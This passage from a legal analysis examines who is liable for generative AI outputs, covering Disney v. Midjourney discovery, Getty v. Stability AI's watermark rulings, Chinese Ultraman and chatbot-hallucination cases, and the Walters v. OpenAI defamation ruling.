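If Judge Kronstadt were to decide that subscribers make the pictures and that Midjourney did not induce them to infringe, the studios' claims over outputs would rest mainly on vicarious liability. If those claims also failed, the studios would have to sue subscribers one by one, and many subscribers would have a plausible fair use defense or little money.

Secondary liability also requires a direct infringer. The subscriber who typed "superhero fight scene" did not choose Spider-Man, so a court might find too little volitional conduct to make the subscriber an infringer. If it also decided that Midjourney merely obeyed a command, nobody would be directly liable for the picture, and the secondary claims over it would fail. This problem did not arise in the earlier cases, because Erlich had selected Hubbard's texts and Cablevision's customers had selected the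 programs.

The *Netcom* court could treat the provider leniently under direct liability partly because contributory liability remained available if the provider knew of an infringement and did nothing. *Cox* has removed that alternative, which gives courts a reason to hold providers directly liable more readily when their systems supply the protected content. Midjourney can answer that the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability deliberately, and that lower courts should not undo that by expanding direct liability. That answer is persuasive for companies like Cox, which transmit whatever their customers send, but less so for a company whose model produced an image of Spider-Man for a user who had not mentioned him.

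If the user-prompt defense succeeds, the studios would still have their claim that Midjourney copied their films for training, which does not depend on any prompt. But if that copying is fair use, Midjourney could sell subscriptions to a service that draws Darth Vader on request without owing Disney anything for those drawings.

### The prompts that did not work

As in the *Times* case, the defendant wants to know how many attempts the examples took. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and the other pictures Midjourney generated alongside them. They refused to disclose prompts they had tried but not used. The court ruled for the studios on June 15, 2026, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*.

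Midjourney argued that unless the studios disclosed their unused prompts, they could misrepresent pictures they had engineered as typical of what other people receive. The court replied that the unused prompts were an "infinitesimal" part of a case involving tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were already working out how to take a statistical sample of the subscriber prompts. The court also held that the unused prompts were lawyers' work product because they would reveal how the studios' lawyers had built the case. Work product is material prepared for litigation, and the other side generally cannot demand it.

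Midjourney argued that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into a service whose terms make prompts public by default. The court disagreed because investigating a defendant before suing it is a normal part of litigation. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney has asked for review of a ruling that limits its access to information about the studios' consumer-facing uses of AI.

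Tushnet worries that the June order makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to obtain the pictures. That difficulty can bear on attribution in a way that a count of failed attempts would not show. If a lawyer first typed "superhero fight scene", received only unfamiliar heroes and then kept adding details until Spider-Man appeared, the sequence would show the user steering the model, even though the final prompt alone might look innocent.

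Repeating an unchanged prompt is different. Suppose "superhero fight scene" produces Spider-Man in one picture out of 200. If subscribers generate 10,000 pictures from that prompt, about 50 will contain him, though no subscriber asked for him. The low rate may reduce damages and help Midjourney show that it tried to prevent copying, but it does not show that the users chose Spider-Man.

Tushnet suggests a way to examine safeguards without exposing the lawyers' strategy. If Midjourney first presented evidence that it had tried to make infringing pictures hard to get, the studios would have to show that its measures did not work. The sample of subscriber prompts could help them do that and would also show how often ordinary users name a character. The court noted that Midjourney is still free to look for the prompts that the studios and their lawyers submitted.

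## Getty Images v. Stability AI: who put the watermark in the picture

Getty Images' case against Stability AI was an unusually clear test of how far users control what a model produces, because hardly anyone wants a photo agency's watermark across a picture. Getty licenses photographs and illustrations and owns the trademarks GETTY IMAGES and ISTOCK. Stability, an English company, offers the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty sued in London in January 2023. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice rejected Stability's argument that the user was responsible for the watermarks, but she found very few infringements (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*).

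### How the watermarks got into the pictures

Getty's websites lay a gray translucent banner with the brand name over each photograph until a customer buys a license. Stable Diffusion was trained on huge collections of captioned web images, and Stability accepted that some came from Getty's sites. In training, software adds random noise to each image and adjusts the model's parameters until the model can predict that noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

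The expert witnesses, Hany Farid for Getty and Thomas Brox for Stability, agreed that the watermarks appeared because the models had learned from watermarked images. A model trained many times on one photograph may memorize the whole photograph. But if the same watermark appears in many different photographs, the model may memorize only the watermark and add it to pictures that copy no particular photograph. One user who asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" got an image with Getty's watermark on it.

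Stability's staff had noticed the watermarks before the first public release in August 2022. One employee wrote that a watermark appeared in architectural pictures "maybe once every 20-25 instances". That September, the chief executive was warned in a message that prompts containing "vector art" very often produced iStock's watermark. From version 1.2 on, developers filtered the training data, at first by removing images with an estimated watermark probability above 50 percent. Both experts thought that even the best filter would miss some watermarked images. In March 2023, employees called the watermarks a "blocker" for launching a new version, SD XL, and worked on removing watermarked images from its training data.

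### What it means to "use" a trademark

A company infringes a UK trademark if it uses a sign identical to the mark in trade, without consent, for identical goods or services. If the sign or the goods or services are only similar, the owner must also show that the public is likely to be confused. Either way, the defendant itself must have used the sign. Courts look for "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control of the use, and ask whether the sign appears in the defendant's own commercial communication.

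This test resembles the American volitional conduct rule and the German test of control over the act, but it concerns who presents the sign to customers, not who made the picture. Justice Smith noted that creating an image does not by itself infringe a trademark. Her trademark ruling is therefore only indirect evidence of how an English court would decide who makes a copy in a copyright case.

Stability relied on decisions of the EU's Court of Justice in favor of online intermediaries. The court had held that Google did not use a brand name by letting advertisers bid on it as a search keyword, that eBay did not use one by displaying its sellers' listings, and that Amazon did not use one by storing a seller's perfume. Each company had only created the technical conditions for someone else to use the brand name, and Stability argued that it had done the same for people who typed prompts.

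### Who controlled the output

Stability's barrister, Hugo Cuddigan, told the court that the user was completely in control of the model, but conceded under questioning that this was an overstatement. He had suggested to Farid, more modestly, that a user gains control by writing a more detailed prompt. Farid partly agreed, but said that a model trained without images of dogs will not draw a dog however often the user asks, and that users have no control over the filters. He contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, in which the user places every pixel.

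The judge accepted this evidence. Stability had chosen the training data and filters for version 2.0 and later versions, and it was responsible for the parameters of the versions it released. Stability hurt its case most by arguing that no relevant consumer wants a watermark, because watermarks spoil pictures. Justice Smith found it very difficult to see how users could then control when one appeared. In her view, only Stability had any meaningful control over the watermarks, so it had done more than Google, eBay or Amazon.

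Stability also pointed to terms that made users responsible for their images. The judge said that even if a user read and remembered such terms, they would not mean that Stability had no control. Stability also argued that anyone who typed "news photo" was responsible for the result, because the documentation for Stable Diffusion put factual depictions of people or events outside the model's scope. The judge held that using the model outside its scope did not amount to misusing it.

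The judge was more open to the defense when the user wants the offending content. Getty's lawyers had accepted that users who prompt a model for sexual images of children commit the crime, and Stability asked why watermarks should be different. She answered that watermarks can appear when nobody is trying to produce them. She added that an ordinary consumer's view of who is responsible may depend on whether the consumer deliberately sought the output. Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its trademarks, so she did not have to decide who is responsible when a user asks for a Getty watermark.

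Her strongest reason does not carry over easily to disputes where the user wanted the output, as when someone types "Yoda" or asks ChatGPT for lyrics. It fits the prompt "superhero fight scene" much better, because that user did not ask for Spider-Man. Her points about training data and filters apply in all of these cases.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

People could use Stable Diffusion in three ways. DreamStudio was a website for ordinary users, and the Developer Platform let customers' software send prompts to Stability's system. Technically skilled users could also download some versions and run them on their own computers. On the two hosted services, Stability could check the prompt and the picture. It modified some prompts that named celebrities and withheld harmful images. It could not do this for a downloaded model, whose user could also change the code or train the model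 further.

The High Court of Justice accepted that Stability had less control over downloaded models but found that it had enough. Stability had trained version 2.1 before anyone downloaded it, and had written the code that users would run. On this reasoning, a company that releases a model remains responsible for its training even when someone else runs the model. Responsibility is less clear when someone else has retrained the model. Stability cited an estimate that users had uploaded tens of thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion. A user who trains one of these on watermarked pictures would also be a cause of the watermarks.

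Stability avoided liability for downloads of the first versions, 1.1 to 1.4, because a university research group, CompVis, had published them on its own pages. Stability had provided the computing power, collaborated on the development and announced the release with links to those pages, but the judge held that this did not make it the publisher. Users' prompts had no bearing on this result. Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable, so the result does not mean that a company can always fund a model and leave the legal risk to its academic partners.

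### Real users' prompts and the lawyers' prompts

For each version, Getty had to prove that at least one real user in the UK had received a watermark. One such user was enough, because Stability had not argued that rare watermarks were too trivial to matter.

Getty's side had produced many watermarks in experiments with long captions from Getty's website, ChatGPT rewordings of those captions, new prompts in the same style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". The judge dismissed all but the short prompts as contrived. She accepted those as representative because there was evidence that real users had typed the two phrases.

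Getty argued that people would paste its captions in as prompts to get a similar picture without paying. Among 470,000 prompts customers entered into Getty's own image generator, 690 matched five or more words of a caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. But in a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stability's users, the only match was "a flower in the middle of the desert".

Stability ran 1,000 real prompts through each of four versions, generating 4,000 images per version, and found no watermarks. The judge gave this little weight because the sample was small. The formula for repeated attempts, (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, supports her view. If one image in 1,300 carried a watermark, a set of 4,000 independent images would contain none about 5 percent of the time. DreamStudio's users had made more than 170 million images by October 2022. At that rate, about 130,000 would have had a watermark.

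The evidence was much weaker for the later versions. In Getty's watermark experiments, 2,600 attempts on SD XL and version 1.6 produced no watermarks. Separate experiments produced four watermarked pictures, but the prompts were captions, a reworded caption and one that included Getty's name. Getty found no example from a real user after these versions came out, and the judge inferred that better filtering of the training data had solved the problem.

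| Version | How Stability offered it | Watermarks real UK users received, as the judge found | Infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.4 | Hosted only | Getty Images and iStock | iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Hosted and downloadable | Getty Images | Getty Images, version 2.1 only |
| SD XL | Hosted and downloadable | None | None |
| 1.6 | Hosted only | None | None |

Getty could have looked for better evidence. Stability held more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated, but its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty did not pursue them. The judge said Getty could not complain afterwards, since it could at least have taken a sample. The news publishers suing OpenAI, by contrast, insisted on 20 million chat logs.

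### How little Getty won

Because the model generates each watermark separately, the judge could not treat one infringing example as proof that others infringed. Her finding that Stability had used a sign identical to ISTOCK rests on a single picture of spaceships, which Getty's solicitor had generated with a "vector art" prompt. The finding for the Getty Images mark rests on a real user's picture of a Japanese temple garden, whose watermark seemed to read "imaiges". Because of the extra letter, the sign was not identical to the mark, but it was similar enough to confuse people.

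People were likely to be confused about whether Getty had supplied the picture or licensed its photographs for training. One American user had asked Getty whether it was legal to use pictures with an iStock watermark, and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. The judge said the number of infringing watermarks in the UK was unknowable. After seeing her draft judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more images, but she refused because Getty had made no arguments about them at trial. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic.

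### The abandoned copyright claim over outputs

Getty had also claimed that some outputs copied its photographs. That claim could have led an English court to decide who makes the copy when a user enters a prompt, but Getty dropped it shortly before closing arguments.

According to the judgment, Getty abandoned the claim partly because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, so Getty already had most of what a court order would have given it. A second ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), quotes a letter of June 20, 2025, in which Getty's side wrote that its decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence". The evidence at trial had evidently weakened the case as well. Justice Smith dismissed the claim and had the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it.

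### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty also dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was over the model itself. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "article" that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

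Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because producing the model's parameters had required copying Getty's photographs. It did not claim that the model contained copies of them. Stability answered that only physical objects count as articles, and that the model had never contained a copy. Getty lost because the parameters were not infringing copies, Faegre Drinker reports. The claim failed for both importing and dealing, according to HSF Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

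Brox had compared the full training collection with the first versions' parameters. The collection was about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times larger than the 3.44 gigabytes of parameters. As with Suno's model, a gap this large does not rule out memorizing a few works, and the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorize individual images. But there was no evidence that it had memorized any photograph in Getty's claim. The Munich court, which held that a model can be a copy, had proof that ChatGPT's models could reproduce the songs at issue. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they first appear to, although an English court might disagree with Munich even on the same facts.

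The English ruling makes it more important who is responsible for an output. In Germany, a provider that blames the user for an output may still be liable for a copy inside the model. On Justice Smith's reading of English law, a copyright owner has no such claim if the provider copied the work abroad and the model has not memorized it. The owner may then have only a claim over outputs, which the provider could defeat by persuading the court that users make the copies.

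### The appeal

In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", but refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings. No court had previously considered the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model. By then Stability had retired all the relevant models. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

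Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, but the appeal does not cover users' control over outputs, the watermarks, or the abandoned claim that outputs copied photographs. If Getty wins, a provider could be liable for importing a model into the UK even if the model has memorized nothing and nobody has prompted it, and the provider could not defend against that claim by blaming users. If Getty loses, copyright owners whose works a provider used for training abroad will have to rely mainly on claims about what the model produces in the UK, and the provider can still argue that its users are responsible for those outputs.

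## Chinese courts: what a provider must do to avoid fault

The English judge decided the watermark claim largely by asking who controlled the output. Chinese courts have put more weight on whether the provider took reasonable care. Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed this as the default rule for AI cases. Under this rule, a provider that took reasonable care can avoid liability even for words its own model wrote, and a careless provider can be liable for a picture that a user did more to shape.

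### Two rulings on Ultraman

A Shanghai company that holds the exclusive Chinese license to Ultraman, a Japanese science fiction hero, sued two AI services and won both cases, on different grounds.

The first defendant ran Tab, a website that turned text into pictures. It had not trained a model itself but used another company's system. In December 2023 the Ultraman licensee found that typing "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to an existing one, and that "Ultraman with long hair" and "Ultraman in cartoon style" produced variations. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the Guangzhou Internet Court held on February 8, 2024 that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, even though the prompts had asked for Ultraman by name. The court presumed from the character's fame that the defendant had access to the works,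 and it also relied on the similarity of the pictures.

Fault became important when the court considered damages. The court found that the website had neglected three duties drawn from China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services. The site had no channel for complaints, did not warn users to respect other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. None of these measures would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman. A complaint channel can shorten an infringement and a warning may deter some users, but a label does not prevent copying.

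The court's order to stop infringing was more demanding. The website had blocked some keywords, but during the trial people could still get Ultraman pictures by using others. The court ordered the provider to make sure that prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the defendant had not trained the model. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* notes that the licensee had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* describes the ruling as already in effect, which suggests that neither side appealed.

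In the second case, users contributed much more. The defendant's platform let them train LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small sets of extra parameters trained on a few pictures. The software adds a LoRA to a large existing model, and the combined model generates the pictures. One user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained a LoRA on them and published it. Other users could then select it, type a prompt and reliably get pictures of Ultraman. The platform argued that it had only integrated open-source models and that its users had supplied all the training pictures.

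On September 25, 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement. It accepted that the platform was not a direct infringer, because nothing showed that it had provided the infringing content itself. Hogan Lovells lists the reasons for contributory liability. The platform had promoted Ultraman LoRAs on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", so it could hardly have missed them. It earned money from memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. Its terms said it would not review uploads, and its complaint channel was not easy to find.

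The court also relied on how consistently a LoRA reproduces a character. Ordinary image generation is fairly random, but adding the Ultraman LoRA made infringing pictures predictable, so the platform should have foreseen them. The frequency of infringing outputs therefore matters more under a duty of care than it did in Munich, because a provider has more reason to guard against common outputs than extremely rare ones.

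The court awarded 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed, and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and take measures against new ones. The licensee appealed, mainly to establish unfair competition as well, but the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on December 30, 2024. After the lawsuit began, the platform had introduced filters and reviews. The first court saw these as proof that the platform could have acted earlier, while the appeal court saw them as a sign that it was not trying to compete unfairly.

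### The same technology, with the opposite result

A Shanghai court reached a different result on similar facts in November 2025. A user had trained a LoRA on pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it on an image platform. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that the court found the user directly liable and cleared the platform. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

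| Court | Who trained what | What users did | Provider's liability | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, 2024 | Another company trained the model | Typed "Ultraman" and variations | Direct | Provider: 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | A user trained a LoRA on the platform | Uploaded pictures; others typed prompts | Contributory | Provider: 30,000 yuan |
| Shanghai, 2025 | A user trained a LoRA on the platform | Uploaded pictures; others typed prompts | None | User: 50,000 yuan |

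Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the Shanghai platform met its duty of care by setting up a complaint mechanism and putting copyright clauses in its user agreement. The Hangzhou platform claimed to have both, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, so a provider that reads only the lists of precautions could easily think it had done enough. The Hangzhou platform's homepage promotion is probably the best explanation for the different outcomes, though the Shanghai judgment was not yet public when Chambers described it.

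### The university campus that did not exist

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave false information about a campus and repeated it when Liang objected. It also wrote that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. Liang sued the chatbot's operator there for 9,999 yuan.

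Liang lost in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the promise did not bind the provider because the chatbot was not a legal person and was not acting as the company's agent. There was also no evidence that the company had programmed it to make such an offer. Because chatbots are so unpredictable, the court did not think Liang could reasonably rely on the promise.

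The court then refused to apply strict product liability. It classified the chatbot as a service because its answers have no standardized, stable quality that could be inspected like a product's. It also feared that strict liability would overburden providers and slow innovation. This policy reason seems to matter more than the classification, because the unpredictability of the answers could equally justify making the company pay for errors. Liang could do even less about them than the company could.

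Liang therefore had to prove fault. The court examined three duties:

- Providers must review strictly for toxic, harmful and illegal content. They do not have to guarantee that every other answer is accurate, which the court considered technically impossible for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.
- They must tell users clearly that answers come from AI and may be wrong, and give conspicuous warnings when a question concerns personal safety or property.
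- They must use the industry's standard methods for improving accuracy, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, counseling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

The provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the security filings that Chinese law requires, and it showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault, and neither side appealed.

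Liang asked an ordinary question and did nothing to provoke a false answer. The provider would therefore have had a weak defense if it had blamed the prompt, but it won without that defense. A Georgia court also considered negligence in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

### A lawyer's invented prison sentence

A provider's warnings are less relevant when a false answer harms someone other than the user. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his name on the Chinese search engine Baidu. The AI answer included a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, along with a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent a formal letter and complained repeatedly, then sued when Baidu did not fully remove the claim.

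Baidu argued that such fabrications are unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that the law should treat the company as a neutral technical service. Courts at two levels rejected this and found Baidu at fault, according to the Legal Daily's *舆论关注"人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案"* (2026). The courts denied Li the money he had asked for, including 150,000 yuan for lost work, because the technology was still at an early stage and Baidu had taken corrective steps.

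The two rulings are compatible. No provider can foresee every false sentence its model will write, but Baidu could foresee this one after Li complained about it. Li had also never agreed to rely on an imperfect tool. Still, a finding of fault without compensation gives a provider little financial reason to correct the next error quickly.

### The user who published the answer

In a ruling reported in March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court considered the opposite excuse, that the tool, not the user, was responsible. After a livestreaming host died, a man asked an AI tool to write a script about the death that would encourage people to look after their health, and then to add material from online reports. The tool searched several articles and revised the text, which he recorded and posted unchanged. The court's *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026) describes these steps, which the defendant documented with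 a screen recording.

The video claimed that the host had streamed for 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pushed for more streaming after a doctor advised rest. The host's agency sued. The defendant answered that AI had written the script from published reports. He had named no sources, had not checked the reports and could not prove the claims. The court held that people who publish AI-generated content must verify it. It ordered an apology and some compensation, and the judgment is final.

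The defendant's prompts contained none of the damaging details, so the tool and its sources would seem more responsible than he was if a court considered only who supplied the content. But he chose to publish the video, and that was his own act regardless of who wrote the script. The agency did not need to blame him for the model's output, and the ruling does not clear the tool's provider. Warnings such as those on Liang's chatbot also make it harder for a user to claim that he trusted the tool.

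### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes. They guide lower courts in applying existing law and do not create new law, but they carry considerable authority, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Article 3 directs judges to consider factors including the precautions a provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

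Article 7 covers provoked outputs, an issue the Munich court left undecided. According to the official text in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), users who maliciously induce a system to produce infringing content, for example with infringing prompts, are liable for the harm. The provider is also liable if it is notified and does not promptly take measures such as stopping the output or blocking the prompts. A similar notice rule applies when unprovoked outputs defame someone or violate their privacy.

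According to CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), the court's research director, Zhou Jiahai, explained this rule by saying that an output depends on training data, parameters and prompts, and that a provider cannot predict and check everything in advance. This is a good argument against expecting perfect filters, but a weaker one for treating a model's output like a stranger's post, since the provider can influence the training data and the parameters, or at least choose which model to offer. The Munich court refused Suno the hosting exemption for this reason.

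Providers cannot just wait for complaints, however. The People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that courts may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers services that know or should know of an infringement and do nothing. The Hangzhou platform, which had Ultraman on its homepage, is an obvious example of such a service. By contrast, knowledge alone would not make a provider contributorily liable in the United States after *Cox*.

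In copyright cases, the guidance assigns responsibility according to each party's control and duty of care. Liu (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that judges should consider each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, the precautions taken and the profits. A copyright owner must first show that the system produced a substantially similar work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data and how the model works. Users who knew or should have known of the earlier work can also be liable, unless they have a defense such as fair use.

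### Is care a clearer test than attribution?

An advantage of a duty of care is that a court does not have to choose between the user and the provider. A user who tricks a filter can be liable, and so can a company that ignored complaints about the same trick. A duty of care also gives providers steps they can take before anyone sues. Attribution offers them less guidance, because direct liability for copying is often strict.

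But the Chinese courts have also considered whose act an output was. The Guangzhou court treated the provider as a direct infringer before it considered fault, and the Hangzhou court treated the platform as a contributor because users had supplied the pictures. The Supreme People's Court's copyright factors include who supplied the training data and who did what during generation. The Munich court used much the same facts to decide whose act an output was. The Chinese guidance sets no rule for weighing these factors, so two judges who agree on the facts could still divide liability differently.

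The required level of care is also hard to predict. A standard based on the market average requires little of a provider if the whole industry tolerates the same problem. Courts may apply a stricter test to more specialized tools. In another Hangzhou case, two companies had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over a tool that wrote fake recommendation posts, because they had neglected their duty of care in both the tool's operation and its purpose (Hangzhou government, *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*, 2026).

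Under a fault rule, some victims will receive nothing even when nobody disputes that the output was wrong. That was tolerable in Liang's case because he suffered no real loss. CTILS raises the possibility that an invented answer could contribute to the death of a child or another vulnerable user. The Hangzhou court's higher standard for medical and companionship services suggests that a provider would then need to do much more than warn users, but the court did not say what. The Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), a commentary by the law professor Sun Haoliang, defends the fault rule by arguing that generative AI, unlike a self-driving car, produces information and does not injure people directly, but that distinction is least convincing when someone dies after following a chatbot's advice.

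The cases also offer little guidance on memorized training data, because the Guangzhou defendant had not trained its model and users had supplied the pictures in the LoRA cases. The Supreme People's Court deliberately left open whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission, because opinions differed too much during drafting. Chinese courts have yet to decide what a company must do to avoid fault when its own training put Ultraman into the model, and whether blocking his name would be enough.

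## Walters v. OpenAI: a user who knew the chatbot could be wrong

The Hangzhou court excused a chatbot's false answer because the provider had taken reasonable care. In May 2025, a Georgia court likewise found OpenAI not at fault in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The court also reasoned that ChatGPT's false accusation did not communicate a fact, because the journalist who received it had good reason to doubt it.

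### A link that ChatGPT could not open

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release that linked to the complaint. He therefore knew roughly what the lawsuit was about before he asked ChatGPT to summarize it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

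In a first conversation, Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then started a second conversation and supplied only the link:

1. Riehl asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, and recommended a legal professional.
2. He entered the link again without any other text. This time ChatGPT's answer claimed to be based on the document and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer, whom it did not name, of embezzlement.
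3. He asked "can you read this" and entered the link a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
4. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one that described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's, had never held either post, and the foundation had not sued him. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also produced the full text of a complaint in this nonexistent case.

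Riehl's link contained the foundation's web address and the word "Complaint". That may have been enough for the model to invent a plausible lawsuit involving the foundation, but Riehl had not supplied Walters's name or the embezzlement allegation. OpenAI says in its brief that Riehl "pushed" for a response after the first refusal, which is close to the user-prompt defense. But he only repeated his request for a summary, and ChatGPT had told him that it could read the document.

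Riehl then checked the story and found no reports of embezzlement by Walters. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news coverage, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, told him that ChatGPT had made everything up. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl needed about an hour and a half to establish this. He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters re-entered the prompts word for word, but ChatGPT did not repeat the error.

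### The grounds for the judgment

Judge Tracie Cason ruled in OpenAI's favor for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking it. A notice below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". AEI, a think tank, notes that the judge also treated as warnings ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and had no information about the period. Riehl had seen ChatGPT give fictional answers before, and he did not believe this one.

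The second reason was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's answer that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable however careful it was. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of that. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut him.

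Goldman, a law professor, points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. A New York University law clinic proposed a more demanding test that would require the claimant to identify a design change that would have prevented the false answer (Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*). Walters might have been able to identify one, because ChatGPT had correctly refused to summarize the link the first time. An expert could have examined whether OpenAI could have made it refuse the second and third times too.

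The judge also classified Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. In US law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings proved its knowledge. The judge disagreed because nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. A provider can rarely know that before the first user reads the answer, because the software writes it in seconds. A public figure therefore has a much better case if the software repeats a false statement after the provider has received a complaint about it. Walters had not told OpenAI about the error before he sued.

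The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no harm. Georgia law ruled out punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. He also could not get punitive or presumed damages because the case involved a matter of public concern and he had not shown actual malice.

The first ground depends almost entirely on the user. The findings on fault depend on OpenAI's conduct and knowledge, although the court counted its warnings to users as part of its care. The damages ground depends partly on the user, because a person is unlikely to lose a job or a customer over an accusation that its only reader rejects. Each ground was sufficient on its own, so OpenAI would have won even if Riehl had believed the accusation.

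### Readers who believe the answer

The first ground is the most useful to other providers, because it could defeat a claim however careless the provider had been. It is also the easiest to question, because a reader who checks a statement usually thinks it might be true. AEI compares OpenAI's argument with the preacher Jerry Falwell's failed libel claim over a parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine. Readers didn't need to ask Falwell whether the advertisement was true, but Riehl searched for news reports, looked up the case number and called Gottlieb. He testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different, real lawsuit against Walters. OpenAI dismissed this suspicion as unreasonable, but most users would know far less than Riehl, a board member who had the real complaint in front of him.

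OpenAI relied on earlier decisions in which cautious language kept a statement from being defamatory. Some of that language, such as "could" and "we believe", qualified the speaker's claim. ChatGPT's notice applied equally to every answer, and the answer about Walters expressed no doubt. When Riehl challenged that answer, ChatGPT replied that the complaint appeared to be genuine. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but...." The comparison is fair in that a general admission that some statements are false does not tell the listener which ones. But it is too harsh on OpenAI, because ChatGPT also gave Riehl specific warnings about the link and the date.

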